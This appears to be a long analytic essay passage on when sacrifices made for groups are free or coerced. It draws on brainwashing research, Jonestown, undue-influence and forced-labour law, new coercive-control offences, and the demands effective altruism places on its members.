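Some sacrifices end when a person leaves a group. Getting up at four to pray, eating plain food and wearing odd clothes are unpleasant enough to put off free riders, but a former member can stop doing them. Giving up savings, qualifications and old friends also puts off free riders, but a former member still has to live without what they gave up. A group that only wanted committed members could often rely on sacrifices that end when a member leaves, so a group that insists on lasting ones must have some other reason for demanding them.

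A group may have reasons for asking members to give up their property other than making it hard to leave. Monks give up theirs because they believe poverty is good for them, and a commune may pool its savings because it believes in equality. In 1818 the Harmony Society, a German religious commune then living in Indiana, burned the book that recorded how much each family had brought. The aim was to make rich and poor members equal, but the fire also destroyed the best evidence a departing member could have used to ask for their money back.

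We can learn more about such rules from how a group treats people who leave than from the reason it gives for them. Catholic canon law gives monks and nuns who leave no right to payment for their past work, but it requires their order to treat them with fairness and charity. By contrast, a Hutterite colony in Manitoba expelled some lifelong members for joining another church, and in *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970) the Supreme Court of Canada rejected their claim to a share of the property they had helped to build up. After that ruling, a Hutterite with doubts would have had good reason to keep quiet about them.

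People sometimes want leaving to be hard. Couples marry partly because marriage makes it harder to walk out after a bad month, so each can rely more on the other. Carvalho similarly interprets some Muslim women's decision to wear a headscarf as a way to commit themselves to religious rules while they study or work among strangers, so that they can take these opportunities and keep their community's respect. A person can freely choose a barrier to leaving if she understands it and has had time to try out the life she is committing herself to. She is much less likely to have chosen it freely if the group adds it after she has joined.

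Leaving can also become difficult without anyone planning it. An organisation may employ people, house them and supply most of their friends, as Leverage Research did for some of its staff in California, because it is convenient to live near work with people one likes. The leaders then deserve less blame than if they had set out to trap anyone, but a member who loses her job, home and friends at once is harmed just as much. Leaders could make leaving easier by putting the lease in her name, paying her enough to save a few months' rent, and encouraging her to keep seeing her old friends. If they refuse because too many people would leave, they are using the difficulty of leaving to keep people in.

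## Brainwashing, undue influence and coercive control

When someone gives everything to a movement, their relatives often say the movement brainwashed them. The word implies that the member never really chose and that their reasons are therefore not worth discussing. The journalist Edward Hunter introduced it to English readers in 1950, when he wrote about Communist China. It caught on during the Korean War, when captured American airmen made false confessions and 21 American prisoners refused to go home.

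### Thought reform in China

In Hong Kong in the mid-1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese people who had been through "thought reform", the Chinese Communist programme for remaking people's beliefs. Most of the Westerners had come out of Chinese prisons. One of them, a French doctor he called Charles Vincent, had gone without sleep for his first eight days and nights in custody. Interrogators accused Vincent of spying, and between sessions his cellmates shouted at him to confess. He invented crimes to satisfy them, and for a time he half believed he had committed them.

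Few of the Westerners remained converts for long after their release. Lifton thought the programme combined brute compulsion with a real appeal to people's guilt and their wish to be better. His 1961 book lists eight features of places where thought reform happens.

| Criterion | What it means |
|---|---|
| Milieu control | The group controls what members read, hear and tell one another |
| Mystical manipulation | Leaders stage events that seem spontaneous or destined |
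| Demand for purity | Members must keep striving for a perfection nobody reaches |
| Cult of confession | Members confess faults to the group, including invented ones |
| Sacred science | The group treats its doctrine as both holy and scientifically certain |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases cut thinking short |
| Doctrine over person | Members reinterpret their own experience when it conflicts with the doctrine |
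| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who has a right to exist, sometimes literally |

The criteria describe a setting, and two people in the same setting can respond differently. Vincent's prison also had guards and chains, but during the 1970s the psychologist Margaret Singer and others argued that new religious groups could achieve much the same result without them. Richardson, in *A Critique of "Brainwashing" Claims About New Religious Movements*, calls these "second generation" theories, in which affection and guilt replace physical force. He points out that they suited parents, therapists and the leaders of competing religions. That is a reason to check the theories carefully, but the new religions had just as strong an interest in denying them.

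### Who joined the Unification Church

Much of the dispute concerned the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon founded in South Korea in 1954. *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) cites a survey of about a thousand Americans in the late 1970s in which 3% had not heard of Moon and only 1% admired him. Parents could not understand why their adult children had left university to sell things on the street for him. Some paid "deprogrammers" large sums to kidnap their children and break their attachment to the church. Yet the church probably never had more than a few thousand members in the West at the time, and only a few hundred in Britain.

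The sociologist Eileen Barker set out to test whether the church's recruitment methods were irresistible. The BRIN archive lists questionnaires from 224 British members and 217 people who attended workshops, along with data on 1,621 applicants. Barker writes in *In God's Name* that workshop guests stayed for a weekend, cut off from the outside world, and could hardly talk to each other without a member present. Members often accompanied them even to the bathroom. If this setting alone could convert people, nearly every guest should have joined.

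In a review of Barker's book, The Spectator (1984) reported that only 10% of the more than 1,000 guests joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. Most of those who joined eventually left without help from deprogrammers. Barker also found that joiners were mostly idealistic, middle-class young people, and that many were already looking for a religious answer to the world's problems.

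These figures rule out a technique that works on everyone and never wears off. They don't show that the 10% chose freely, since deception can fail on most people and still work on the rest. Barker counted people as choosing if they used their memories and values to decide between possible futures they could imagine. Hilda, the bank manager who opened the safe for a robber with an empty gun, could have done that. Barker's definition therefore excludes people who are controlled like puppets, but it doesn't distinguish voluntary choices from forced ones.

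Defenders of the idea of mind control reply that 4% is high compared with the roughly 1% of people at Billy Graham's rallies who answered the call to come forward, and who then went home to their jobs. But people who have agreed to spend a weekend at a religious workshop are presumably more interested than the average person in a stadium. The defenders also compare mind control to a fishing net, which is still a net even if most fish swim through it. That is fair, but if the methods alone make something mind control, we can't infer from the label what it did to any particular member.

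### Why people stay

The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued in 1998 that researchers had wrongly focused on why people join groups instead of why they stay. In his view, people may join for ordinary reasons, and brainwashing, where it happens, is one of several things that can make leaving harder. He described brainwashing as a series of psychological stages and predicted how members would behave if leaders systematically took them through it.

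Zablocki thought we could measure the change. If a member says one year that she would leave for $10,000, and the next year that it would take $100,000, her exit costs have gone up. But the same thing happens in a happy marriage. To show that brainwashing caused the rise, we would need to compare her with members who had belonged just as long but had not been through its stages.

Barker's 90% figure doesn't count against Zablocki's theory, which isn't about recruitment. He has more trouble explaining why most of the joiners left on their own, since a church that had mastered brainwashing should have kept more of them. He could answer that only a small core ever went through the whole process. Dick Anthony, a psychologist and one of his main critics, thought the theory merely expressed disapproval of certain conversions in scientific language. *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing* (2020)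 describes a continuing conflict among sociologists over whether brainwashing is a scientific concept.

Barker's account of a woman she calls Amy shows how much can happen to someone after she joins a group. Amy went to some yoga classes in the 1970s and liked the group that ran them, because it combined meditation with schools for orphans and disaster relief. She moved in. The group cut her off from her family, and if two members became close, it might send them to different parts of the world. When she expressed doubts, older members told her not to intellectualise. She fasted often and slept little. At a training centre in a remote part of South America, she endured sexual abuse under the pretext of lessons in detachment. Later she took part in an attempted hijacking and went to prison.

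Another young woman's trainer encouraged her to kill herself as a revolutionary gesture, and he wrote the leaflets that the group handed out when she died. She may have believed in the cause completely, but he had planned the publicity for her death in advance, which is better evidence of whether she was manipulated than her sincerity is.

Barker refuses to call Amy either evil or a brainwashed zombie, because no single event turned her from an idealist into a hijacker. That seems right, although Amy's story includes several of Lifton's criteria. We learn more from a list of what the trainer did to her than from the word "brainwashing".

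### What the psychologists decided

In the 1980s Singer chaired an American Psychological Association (APA) task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control. An APA board rejected the task force's report in May 1987, saying that it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed critical approach. The board added that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

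The APA only refused to endorse one report. It did not find that groups never overpower their members' judgment, and it had no reason to consider whether a particular group lied to its recruits. People on both sides have overstated what the APA decided. For example, in *United States v. Fishman* (1990), a man charged with mail fraud blamed the influence of the Church of Scientology. According to National Law Review's *When Persuasion Becomes a Crime* (2026), the court excluded Singer's testimony partly because it believed the APA had rejected her theory on the evidence.

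### Scoring a group

Steven Hassan, a counsellor who belonged to the Unification Church in the 1970s, developed the BITE model, a widely used checklist for assessing how far a group controls its members' behaviour, information, thoughts and emotions. The *National Law Review* article, an opinion piece that takes the defendants' side in a recent criminal case, reports that an FBI bulletin cited the model and that a Department of Labor official recommended it for explaining how traffickers control people. If investigators are going to rely on the model, we need to know whether it works.

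To test the model well, researchers would ask people who didn't know a group's reputation to score it, then check whether members of high-scoring groups were more likely to have been deceived or unable to leave. Hassan's 2020 doctoral thesis presented quantitative research on the model. But surveys of former members, a common source of evidence in this field, can show only that certain practices tend to go together. The answers also depend on which former members take part. In Flo Conway and colleagues' early survey of 426 people, 70% had been through deprogramming, which taught many of them to see their experience as mind control. In Michael Langone's later survey of 301 people from 101 groups, 13% had been deprogrammed and 60% had left without any intervention.

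Monasteries and armies would score high. A Benedictine monk gives up his property, rises when the bell rings and obeys the abbot, and under the original Rule he can't accept a letter without permission. An army tells recruits when to sleep and how to cut their hair, trains them to obey without arguing, and can imprison them for leaving. A fraudulent investment club that meets once a month would score very low but could still cheat Martin out of his $40,000.

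The checklist usefully measures how much of a person's life a group controls, but not whether the person agreed to that control. Catholic canon law requires at least a year as a novice and then at least three years under temporary vows before a monk can commit himself for life. By then he has a good idea of what he is promising. A volunteer soldier has less opportunity to try out the life, but the contract states the term of service. A conscript is clearly under coercion.

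*Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026), an inquiry report from the Parliament of Victoria, Australia, proposes three better questions. Did members join voluntarily, with an informed understanding of the group? Can they express doubt without punishment or rejection? Can they leave without serious consequences, such as losing their family, friends or financial security? The third question needs some care, because a monk who leaves on good terms also loses a great deal.

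The committee states that these signs reliably distinguish safe groups from coercive ones, but its evidence can't show how reliable they are. It drew on 291 submissions and 317 responses to an anonymous questionnaire, and 94.9% of questionnaire respondents reported psychological harm. People who have suffered harm are much more likely than contented members to respond to such an inquiry. *Anti-Cultism Down Under. 1. The Victorian Inquiry Report Release Debacle* (Doherty, 2026) calls the committee's conclusions biased and unsubstantiated. The testimony can still establish that serious abuse occurs, but not how common it is.

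### Jonestown

People who argue that groups can control minds usually cite the deaths at Jonestown, Jim Jones's settlement in Guyana. On 18 November 1978, gunmen from his Peoples Temple murdered Leo Ryan, an American congressman who had come to investigate, and four other people at a nearby airstrip. Jones then told his followers that soldiers would come and torture their children, and that they should all die first. Just over 900 people died at the settlement, nearly all from cyanide.

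About 300 of the dead were children. Adults squirted poison into the mouths of the youngest, whose deaths were murder, not self-sacrifice. A Guyanese pathologist reported needle marks on many of the adults he examined, but nobody established how many people died by injection. Those who were killed this way without their consent were also murdered.

Most of the other adults drank the poison with armed guards around them. They were deep in the jungle, and the Temple had taken their passports. If they drank because they expected the guards to shoot them otherwise, they died under coercion. If they drank because they believed Jones about the soldiers, then, like Hilda, they acted non-voluntarily because of a false belief. The children died first, and some parents who would have refused an hour earlier may have felt they had nothing left to live for.

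Jones had rehearsed the poisoning on earlier nights, when he had people drink what he said was poison and told them afterwards that it had been a test of loyalty. Someone who had been through a rehearsal might have joined the queue on the last night expecting another. Others had shown in rehearsal that they would die if he asked, or at least that they would not be the first to refuse in front of everyone.

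Force and lies still don't explain everyone. Armed guards also drank the poison, though nobody was guarding them. When Christine Miller argued on the last night that the children deserved to live, other members shouted her down. Some of the dead left notes defending Jones and the community. The most devoted members probably died willingly for a cause they had given years to, although Jones had controlled most of what they knew about the outside world. "Mass suicide" and "mass murder" are each accurate for some of the dead, and for many of them nobody can now tell which applies.

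### Getting a gift back

Undue influence, a much older idea than brainwashing, is a legal ground for setting aside a gift or contract because one party's power over the other displaced free judgment. Courts can apply it to gifts to religious leaders without a theory of brainwashing. In English law, a person who wants a gift back can start by showing that they placed trust and confidence in the recipient and that the gift was too large to explain by ordinary motives. The recipient then has to show that the giver acted freely. Advice from someone independent who understood the whole situation is good evidence that the giver did.

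The leading case is *Allcard v. Skinner* (1887). Miss Allcard joined an Anglican sisterhood, took vows of poverty and obedience, and gave it about £7,000. The rules told the sisters to treat the superior's voice as the voice of God and not to seek outside advice without her permission. The judges found that Miss Allcard had joined willingly and that the superior had not deceived her or kept the money for herself. They still held that when Miss Allcard left, she could have reclaimed what remained of the money, because she had not been free to seek outside advice. But she waited about six years to sue, and a majority of the court decided that this was too long.

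A court can therefore undo a gift without finding that the recipient did anything wicked. Martin would have a reasonable case if he had trusted the organisers with his affairs, since he gave them all his savings in one evening without outside advice. A judge would probably let Ines's gift stand even though it was just as large, because she had read the accounts, talked to outsiders and waited three months.

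A claim of undue influence is stronger when recruiters have deceived the recruit. In 1979 two members of the Unification Church approached David Molko, a law graduate, at a bus stop in San Francisco and denied having any religious connection. He learned who they were only after days of lectures and group activities, and he later gave the church $6,000. In 1988 the California Supreme Court let his claims for fraud and for the return of his money go to trial. Because the recruiters hid who they were, Molko could not make an informed decision at the start about whether to expose himself to intense persuasion.

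### Forced labour without chains

Criminal law needs a stricter test, because a defendant may lose years of freedom. In *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), two men with intellectual disabilities had worked on a Michigan dairy farm seven days a week for no pay. The Supreme Court held that involuntary servitude required physical or legal coercion, not just psychological pressure. Congress responded in 2000 with a forced labour law that also covers threats of "serious harm". In 2008 it defined serious harm to include psychological, financial and reputational harm. The harm must be serious enough to make a reasonable person of the same background, in the same circumstances, keep working to avoid it. This test is close to Olsaretti's standard, under which a choice is forced if the alternatives are objectively unacceptable.

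NXIVM, a self-improvement company based near Albany, New York, was a fairly clear case of coercion. Its leader, Keith Raniere, secretly headed a society in which women called "masters" commanded others called "slaves". Recruiters described the society as a women's group and hid Raniere's role. To join, a woman had to hand over "collateral", such as naked photographs or damaging statements about her family. Members then had to obey orders, some of them sexual, or risk its release. This was blackmail, and it would have been coercion whatever the women believed. A jury convicted Raniere in 2019 of crimes including sex trafficking and forced labour conspiracy. A judge sentenced him to 120 years in prison, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2022.

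OneTaste, a San Francisco company that sold courses in "orgasmic meditation", is a harder case. In June 2025 a jury convicted its founder, Nicole Daedone, and its former head of sales, Rachel Cherwitz, of forced labour conspiracy. In *Onetaste Founder Nicole Daedone Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison*, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn describe how the two women encouraged members to borrow money for expensive courses, watched them constantly in shared homes, deprived them of sleep and collected details of past trauma. Members often worked seven days a week for little or no pay. According to trial testimony, some performed sex acts with investors and clients under threat of dismissal, ostracism and financial or spiritual ruin.

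The defence argued that the witnesses had chosen all this. The *National Law Review* article stresses that all nine women who testified had left OneTaste voluntarily, and that none said anyone had physically stopped her from leaving. This does not establish that the witnesses chose freely, because a woman who eventually leaves may still have worked for months under a threat. The article also presents the case as a prosecution for persuasive ideas. The debts, surveillance and threats are hard to reconcile with that description, because none of them depend on whether the ideas were convincing.

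The defence has a better point about how the prosecution treated consent. One witness said she had been happy and that her happiness was part of the brainwashing. If happiness counts as evidence of brainwashing and misery as evidence of abuse, nothing a member says can help the defendant. "Spiritual ruin" is also a doubtful kind of threat. A preacher who sincerely warns that people who leave will lose their souls is predicting harm, not threatening to cause it.

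The article also objects that a prosecutor told the jury it didn't need to decide whether the women had suffered serious harm, but the charge was conspiracy, which concerns what the defendants agreed to do. A more worrying complaint is that the judge excluded defence witnesses unless they had been with the prosecution's witnesses around the clock. If that is accurate, jurors lost a chance to hear from other members about whether the threats were real.

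In August 2025 Judge Diane Gujarati refused to overturn the verdict, as Salvatore (2025) reported in *OneTaste Execs Lose Acquittal Bid In Forced Labor Case*. On 30 March 2026 she sentenced Daedone to nine years in prison and Cherwitz to six and a half. Daedone could have received 20 years, according to Courthouse News' *Judge blasts lack of remorse from 'sex cult' founder*. Gujarati also ordered Daedone to forfeit $12 million, the price Daedone had sold the company for, and awarded seven victims about $888,000. By late May the defence had filed notice of appeal and, according to WTOP, the lawyer Alan Dershowitz had told reporters he would ask President Trump to pardon both women.

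### Punishing a pattern of control

Some harmful groups never extract labour or make a threat that would be a crime on its own. They may still use coercive control, a sustained pattern of isolation, monitoring, threats and dependence that dominates another person. England and Wales made coercive control an offence in 2015. *Coercive Control as Mitigation at Sentencing* (Bettinson, 2025) explains that the offence applies only within intimate or family relationships. A leader who takes an unrelated follower's wages, reads her messages and stops her from seeing friends therefore does not commit this offence, although a husband who did the same to his wife could go to prison.

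The Family Survival Trust's *Coercive Control in Cultic Groups in the United Kingdom* (2025) argues that the same behaviour should be criminal in any group, whatever the relationship between the people involved. It is hard to see why a follower deserves less protection than a wife. But control in a group is often spread among many people. One member watches the door, another reports other members' doubts and a third refuses to speak to anyone who leaves, and each may be afraid of the others.

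The Victorian committee rejected extending family violence law partly for this reason. It wants a separate offence that applies when control is so pervasive that a person can't live, think or act independently of the group. Prosecutors would have to prove a sustained pattern of conduct, and that the accused either intended to control the victim or should have known the conduct would do so. Members who enforced the rules out of fear would bear less blame than the people who created and benefited from the system.

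Under the committee's proposal, apparent consent would be no defence if coercive conditions had produced it. A court might infer coercion just because someone agreed to something strange. To avoid this, prosecutors would have to prove the coercive conditions first, from evidence such as confiscated documents or punishments for doubt. According to the Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults* (2026), the committee tabled its report on 29 July 2026, and the state government has six months to respond. The committee wants the state's law reform commission to work out the details by July 2028.

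France already has such an offence. A 2001 law made it a crime to take fraudulent advantage of someone in a state of "psychological or physical subjection". A speaker in a committee of the Assemblée nationale explained that a government bill introduced in 2023 would also punish creating that state, even without proof of fraudulent abuse. The Sénat deleted the new offence at one stage, but the final text included it.

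*LOI no 2024-420 du 10 mai 2024* (French Parliament, 2024) makes it a crime to put or keep a person in subjection through serious or repeated pressure, or through techniques likely to impair their judgment. The offence applies only if the subjection seriously damages the person's health or leads them to do something seriously harmful to themselves. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €375,000. It rises to five years and €750,000 if the offender leads a group whose activities create or exploit subjection, and to seven years and €1 million for members of such a group who commit the offence as an organised gang.

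Because the law requires serious harm, it doesn't apply to most eccentric but contented groups. But many sacrifices, including freely made ones, seriously harm the person who makes them, so whether the law applies to them depends almost entirely on what counts as subjection. "Repeated pressure" could describe what Amy's trainer does, or a friend's weekly requests that Martin give more.

The same law treats consent more carefully in a separate offence of pressing sick people to abandon medical treatment. There is no offence if the circumstances show that the patient made a free and informed decision after receiving clear and complete information about the consequences. This exception doesn't apply if someone had put or kept the patient in a state of subjection. A healer who cuts a patient off from her family and wears her down therefore cannot rely on her consent, even after explaining the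 risks.

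## Effective altruism and demanding moral arguments

None of these laws would apply to a student who reads an essay in a library, can't find a mistake in it, and gives away half her income for the next forty years. Nobody has isolated or threatened her, and the only pressure on her, if there was any, came from the essay's argument.

The best-known argument of this kind is in the philosopher Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). He wrote it in November 1971, when at least nine million refugees from East Bengal needed food and shelter. Britain had given £14.75 million to help them, while its share of the cost of developing the Concorde airliner had already passed £275 million. According to Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, the essay inspired the modern effective giving movement.

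### The child in the pond

Singer imagines walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Wading in would muddy his clothes, but he clearly ought to do it. An online *Study Guide* to the essay sets out the argument behind the example:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter or medical care are very bad.
2. We can prevent some of this by giving to effective charities instead of buying things for ourselves.
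3. Many of the things we buy are not morally significant.
4. If we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant, we ought to do it.
5. So we ought to give the money to effective charities instead of buying those things.

Few people would deny the first premise. The second is a factual claim, and the guide supports it with the claim that a few thousand dollars given to the best charities can save a child's life. As for the third, someone who thinks designer clothes are part of their identity might reconsider if asked whether they would let a child drown to keep the clothes.

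That leaves the fourth premise. We could reject it by saying that our only duty is to do no harm, but then it would be fine to sit beside the pond and watch the child drown, as long as we hadn't pushed the child in. Singer thinks neither distance nor the number of other people who could help makes a moral difference. He argues that we may have to give more than £5 even if £5 from everyone would be enough for the refugees, because most people won't give it and a second £5 from the same person will still prevent suffering.

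Singer himself prefers a stronger principle, that we ought to prevent something bad unless doing so would mean sacrificing something of comparable importance. Murphy describes a donor, Sally, who lives on $20,000 of her $60,000 income and gives away the rest. If it costs $5,000 to save a life, she saves eight people a year. But Murphy points out that she could give another $2,000 if she took in a flatmate, and the ninth person's life matters as much as the first person's. On the stronger principle, she may have to keep giving until another gift would cause her as much suffering as it prevented.

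The weaker principle in premise 4 seems to let her stop giving much earlier, but this depends on whether we apply it to each gift or to all of them together. Each gift might require no significant sacrifice, even if together they take away most of what she enjoys. The *Study Guide* compares this with giving up one second of life, which is trivial once but adds up to a whole life if repeated often enough. It concludes that we should judge the whole pattern of sacrifices, and that people may keep a good deal for the projects that matter most to them.

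This seems right, but it doesn't tell Sally where to stop. The guide suggests that global poverty is more like an endless line of ponds, each with a drowning child in it. Anyone who rests has to leave a child they could have saved, and some people find this very hard to accept.

### Persuasion, pressure and guilt

An argument can leave the listener without an excuse, as a good proof does, without pressuring them. Singer states his assumptions, answers objections to them, and tells anyone who doesn't think starvation is bad that they "need read no further". A reader who feels cornered may simply be noticing a strong reason to give.

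People can still use Singer's argument to pressure someone. Suppose Martin says he can't find the mistake but doesn't believe the conclusion. That can be reasonable, because an unbelievable conclusion is some evidence that a premise is false. Singer disagrees. He thinks the conclusion stands, however strange it seems, unless someone finds a flaw in the argument. An organiser who shares Singer's view can say so and let Martin go home to think. But if the organiser treats Martin's doubt as a confession of selfishness and hands him a donation form, the organiser is pressuring him, even if every premise is true.

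Whether Martin's guilt is warranted depends partly on whether Singer is right. But the *Study Guide* says that someone can do wrong without deserving as much blame as another person whose act is equally wrong. A child drowning in front of us is almost impossible to ignore, so a man who walks past shows an appalling lack of concern. Someone who buys a coat instead of giving to charity may not be thinking about distant children. The two failures could be equally wrong, but the second person deserves less blame. If the organiser tells Martin that his holiday makes him no better than the man who ignores the drowning child, the organiser is trying to make him feel guiltier than Singer's argument warrants.

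*Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* (Gleiberman, 2023) quotes the effective altruist blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote in 2012 that spending $800 on a laptop meant one African child had died. He may have believed the figure, but if saving a life takes $5,000, $800 is only about a sixth of the amount needed. A reader who felt guilty about a whole death would then feel about six times too much guilt, even before considering how much blame they deserved.

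### Would it be good to be a saint?

In *Moral Saints*, Susan Wolf (1982) doubts that we should want to be as morally good as possible. A person who spends all their time raising money for Oxfam isn't reading novels or playing the oboe. Nobody needs to do any particular one of these activities, but a life with no room for any of them seems barren. Wolf thinks no plausible argument could justify making a duck pâté over the best alternative use of the same resources. People can enjoy fine cooking only if they decide not to justify everything they do in this way, and a moral saint would never decide that.

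Wolf distinguishes moral sacrifice from that of an Olympic swimmer, who gives up a great deal because she wants to swim more than she wants other things. The desire to be as morally good as possible seems to have authority over a person's other desires, so giving things up for it feels like obeying an order. That feeling doesn't make the sacrifice unfree, just as Luther's sense that he could do no other didn't make his stand unfree, but it may keep a person from ever asking whether she wants to go on.

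Robert Adams (1984) replies in *Saints* that saints have joys other people don't know, and that the people we usually call saints were rarely dull. Carbonell (2009), in *What Moral Saints Look Like*, considers the life of a living moral saint and finds it "not so bad after all". These replies show that a saint's life can go well, but not that it usually does, because someone who tried to live like that and collapsed at twenty-six would probably never become known as a saint.

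In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams made a different objection to utilitarianism, the view that we ought to do whatever produces the most well-being overall. In his example, George, an unemployed chemist, turns down a job developing chemical weapons because he opposes them. His family needs the money, and the person who takes the job instead will make the weapons more dangerous. According to utilitarianism, George should take the job. Williams thought it absurd to expect a man to set aside a conviction he has built his life around whenever doing so would produce more well-being.

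The philosopher Elizabeth Ashford replies that any plausible morality asks people to set aside their commitments in an emergency, and that extreme poverty in a rich world is a constant emergency. Venkatesh (2024), in *Williams's Integrity Objection as a Psychological Problem*, sympathises with this reply but thinks Williams had a further problem in mind. A utilitarian has to treat her own projects as no more important than anyone else's and be ready to drop them, and it is doubtful that a person can be deeply committed to anything on those terms.

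Singer's argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism, and its weaker version leaves room for commitments. But a member who applies the stronger version to every decision may well have the problem Venkatesh describes.

### A kidney for a stranger

Zell Kravinsky, an American property investor, gave away almost all of his $45 million fortune and lived on about $60,000 a year. He then gave one of his kidneys to a stranger. Studies put the risk of dying from the operation at 1 in 4,000, so he reasoned that keeping the kidney would mean valuing his own life at 4,000 times the stranger's.

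Admirers see Kravinsky as a moral pioneer who thought of a way to help that hardly anyone had considered, and then did it. Others have since done the same, including an effective altruist who gave a kidney to a stranger in 2011 after reading that the risk of dying was 1 in 3,000. He compared taking that risk to giving his life to save 3,000 people. To a critic, Kravinsky may look more like one of Wolf's saints, denying himself things out of something like self-hatred.

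The critic can also object to his reasoning. People might refuse to give a kidney because they fear the pain, or because their own child might need it one day. Neither reason implies that they value their lives at 4,000 times a stranger's. The stranger might also have survived for years on dialysis without the transplant.

But Kravinsky could accept all this and still think the gift worthwhile, and a mistake in his reasoning wouldn't show that someone had made the choice for him. Singer heard about him in 2004, three years before the first effective altruist organisations began, so the movement can't have persuaded him to give. His admirers and critics mainly disagree about whether the gift was wise, and could agree that he made it freely.

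### The misery trap

Later members encountered the same kind of arithmetic and had friends who took it seriously. One recalled that in early 2016 an inner voice converted everything he spent into a fraction of a life he could have saved. At $5,000 per life saved, a $50 dinner equals a hundredth of a life. Most of the effective altruists he told thought this seemed reasonable.

Julia Wise, an early effective altruist, used to ask herself in the supermarket whether she needed ice cream as much as a poor woman needed to get her child vaccinated. She also decided that having children would be immoral because they would take too much of her time and money. When her father said this didn't sound like a way to be happy, she told him her happiness was not the point. She later realised the decision was making her miserable and changed her mind.

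Another member moved to the San Francisco Bay Area straight after college and shared a cramped flat with five other people. They lived mostly on oatmeal that the previous tenants had left behind, because they thought it was wrong to spend money. The member then felt bad for not doing more after meeting some Australians who had eaten from rubbish bins and slept seven to a hallway so they could give away everything they earned.

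Nobody had ordered anyone in that flat to live on oatmeal, but Singer observed that what people are likely to do depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. He hoped higher standards would make rich people more generous, but in the flat they made someone with almost nothing to spare feel selfish.

Some people in and around the movement call this the "misery trap". The whole community repeats the clear principle of doing the most good, but each member has to work out alone when to stop. These stories come from a handful of people, so they show that the trap exists but not how common it is.

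The member from the flat later concluded that self-sacrifice can't be a general policy. Someone who jumps in front of a runaway trolley may save six people, but can only do it once, and there are millions of trolleys. A reader of that account remembered getting into a car with more people than seat belts. The group made sure that a member they considered especially important had one, and the reader went without. The reader later regretted this, less because of the danger than because it reinforced the idea that their safety didn't matter much.

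### How much do members give up?

Defenders of effective altruism say that these problems belong mostly to its early years. By 2022 Wise and her husband had three children, and he wrote that such trade-offs hadn't seriously stressed them for more than ten years. He doubted that many members would still find the dinner arithmetic reasonable. He would warn anyone who described it to him that it makes people miserable, raises very little extra money and leads to burnout.

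Many members also say that giving reduces their happiness only a little or not at all. Murphy notes that some enjoy being thrifty, and that the movement offers interesting company and a sense of being part of something new. He thinks most members are more like Nora or Brenda, who lost little or gained from their changes, than like Sally, but he admits he has no compelling evidence for this.

The movement has also developed ways to limit what members give up. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge 10% of their income, which still leaves most people in rich societies with a comfortable life. Wise and her husband decided every six months how much to give, then treated the rest as theirs to spend. Bernadette Young, another early member, was happy to give away half her income over her lifetime. She said that giving up having a child to raise this to 55% would be a greater sacrifice for her than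 giving the first 50%.

Even Gleiberman, a critic, gives some evidence that members no longer have to live very frugally. By 2022 the movement's funders were paying for members' therapy, cleaners and personal assistants, and the Centre for Effective Altruism had bought a manor house near Oxford for just under £15 million. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote that frugality used to be a hard-to-fake sign of altruism but no longer worked as one. By then, many members were contributing through their careers instead of donations, and this can also be a large sacrifice.

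It is less clear that the trap has gone. The 2011 wording of the pledge was to give "at least" 10%, and someone who finds Singer's argument convincing may not feel entitled to stop at that minimum. New members also have to work through the argument for themselves. One member who had done so said they had already given up money, time, relationships and other career opportunities that they couldn't get back. They called themselves the movement's "bycatch", a term for the unwanted fish in a trawler's net.

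A survey of current members would miss many such people, because those who suffered most are more likely to have left. A better study would follow everyone who joined in a given year and ask five years later about their health, debts and friendships, whether or not they were still members.

The usual advice on self-care has a weakness too. The *Study Guide* says that rest is justified if it helps someone save more lives in the long run. But a member who accepts this has to justify every pleasure by its usefulness. One member joked that an ice cream becomes "anti-burnout ice cream", and a baby an "anti-burnout kid". This resembles the problem Venkatesh finds in Williams.

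Wise's budget works better because she didn't have to justify buying ice cream with money she had already set aside for herself. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan objected in 2015 that a movement committed to doing the most good can't explain why its members may live comfortably. Singer's weaker principle offers one explanation, since it never requires people to give up anything morally significant. A member who relies on it can keep 90% of her income without having to show that this makes her more productive.

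### Poverty in public, AI in private

Members also need to know what cause they are making sacrifices for. Gleiberman argues that effective altruism long presented itself to the public as a movement against global poverty, while its leaders and its most involved members cared more about preventing human extinction, especially from AI. Gleiberman spent four years reading what effective altruists published online, without interviewing them, and based the paper on 4,836 texts.

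Toby Ord was already working at an Oxford institute that studied risks to humanity's survival ("x-risks") when he came up with the idea for Giving What We Can. In 2011 one of that organisation's leaders, writing under a pseudonym, recommended that the future 80,000 Hours talk about "lives saved" in public and "let hardcore members hear about x-risk". In 2015 Yudkowsky argued that such risks couldn't be the movement's public face because only sending money to Africa was immediately recognisable as good. The Centre for Effective Altruism described recruitment as a funnel, with a broad audience at the top and a small, committed core at the bottom.

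Some insiders were uneasy about how the movement communicated. In 2017 the blogger Ozy Brennan urged members to simply say which cause they thought was best. A year later another insider said, admitting to some exaggeration, that the movement's communication resembled "a conspiracy or a church".

Effective altruists have several replies. People may start with poverty and move on to AI because they find the arguments convincing. One member who did this over several years "never felt duped", and thought being open to unusual causes was part of the point. 80,000 Hours has put AI and other extinction risks at the top of its public list of problems since 2016, and Gleiberman's evidence comes from pages anyone could read. By the Centre for Effective Altruism's figures, most of the movement's grant money up to 2023 went to global health and development, so poverty wasn't just a front. By 2019 a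 guide for local groups was warning that people who came for poverty and heard a talk about AI might feel misled.

Gleiberman accepts that members sincerely believe they are doing good. But on Breakey's account, sincere people can still manipulate others by leaving out what might put them off. The advice from 2011 fails his sunlight test, since it wouldn't have worked if the organisation had told newcomers about it. We can't tell from a few such remarks how many recruiters followed this advice, but some influential people clearly thought about what newcomers should hear first, and honesty was not always their main concern.

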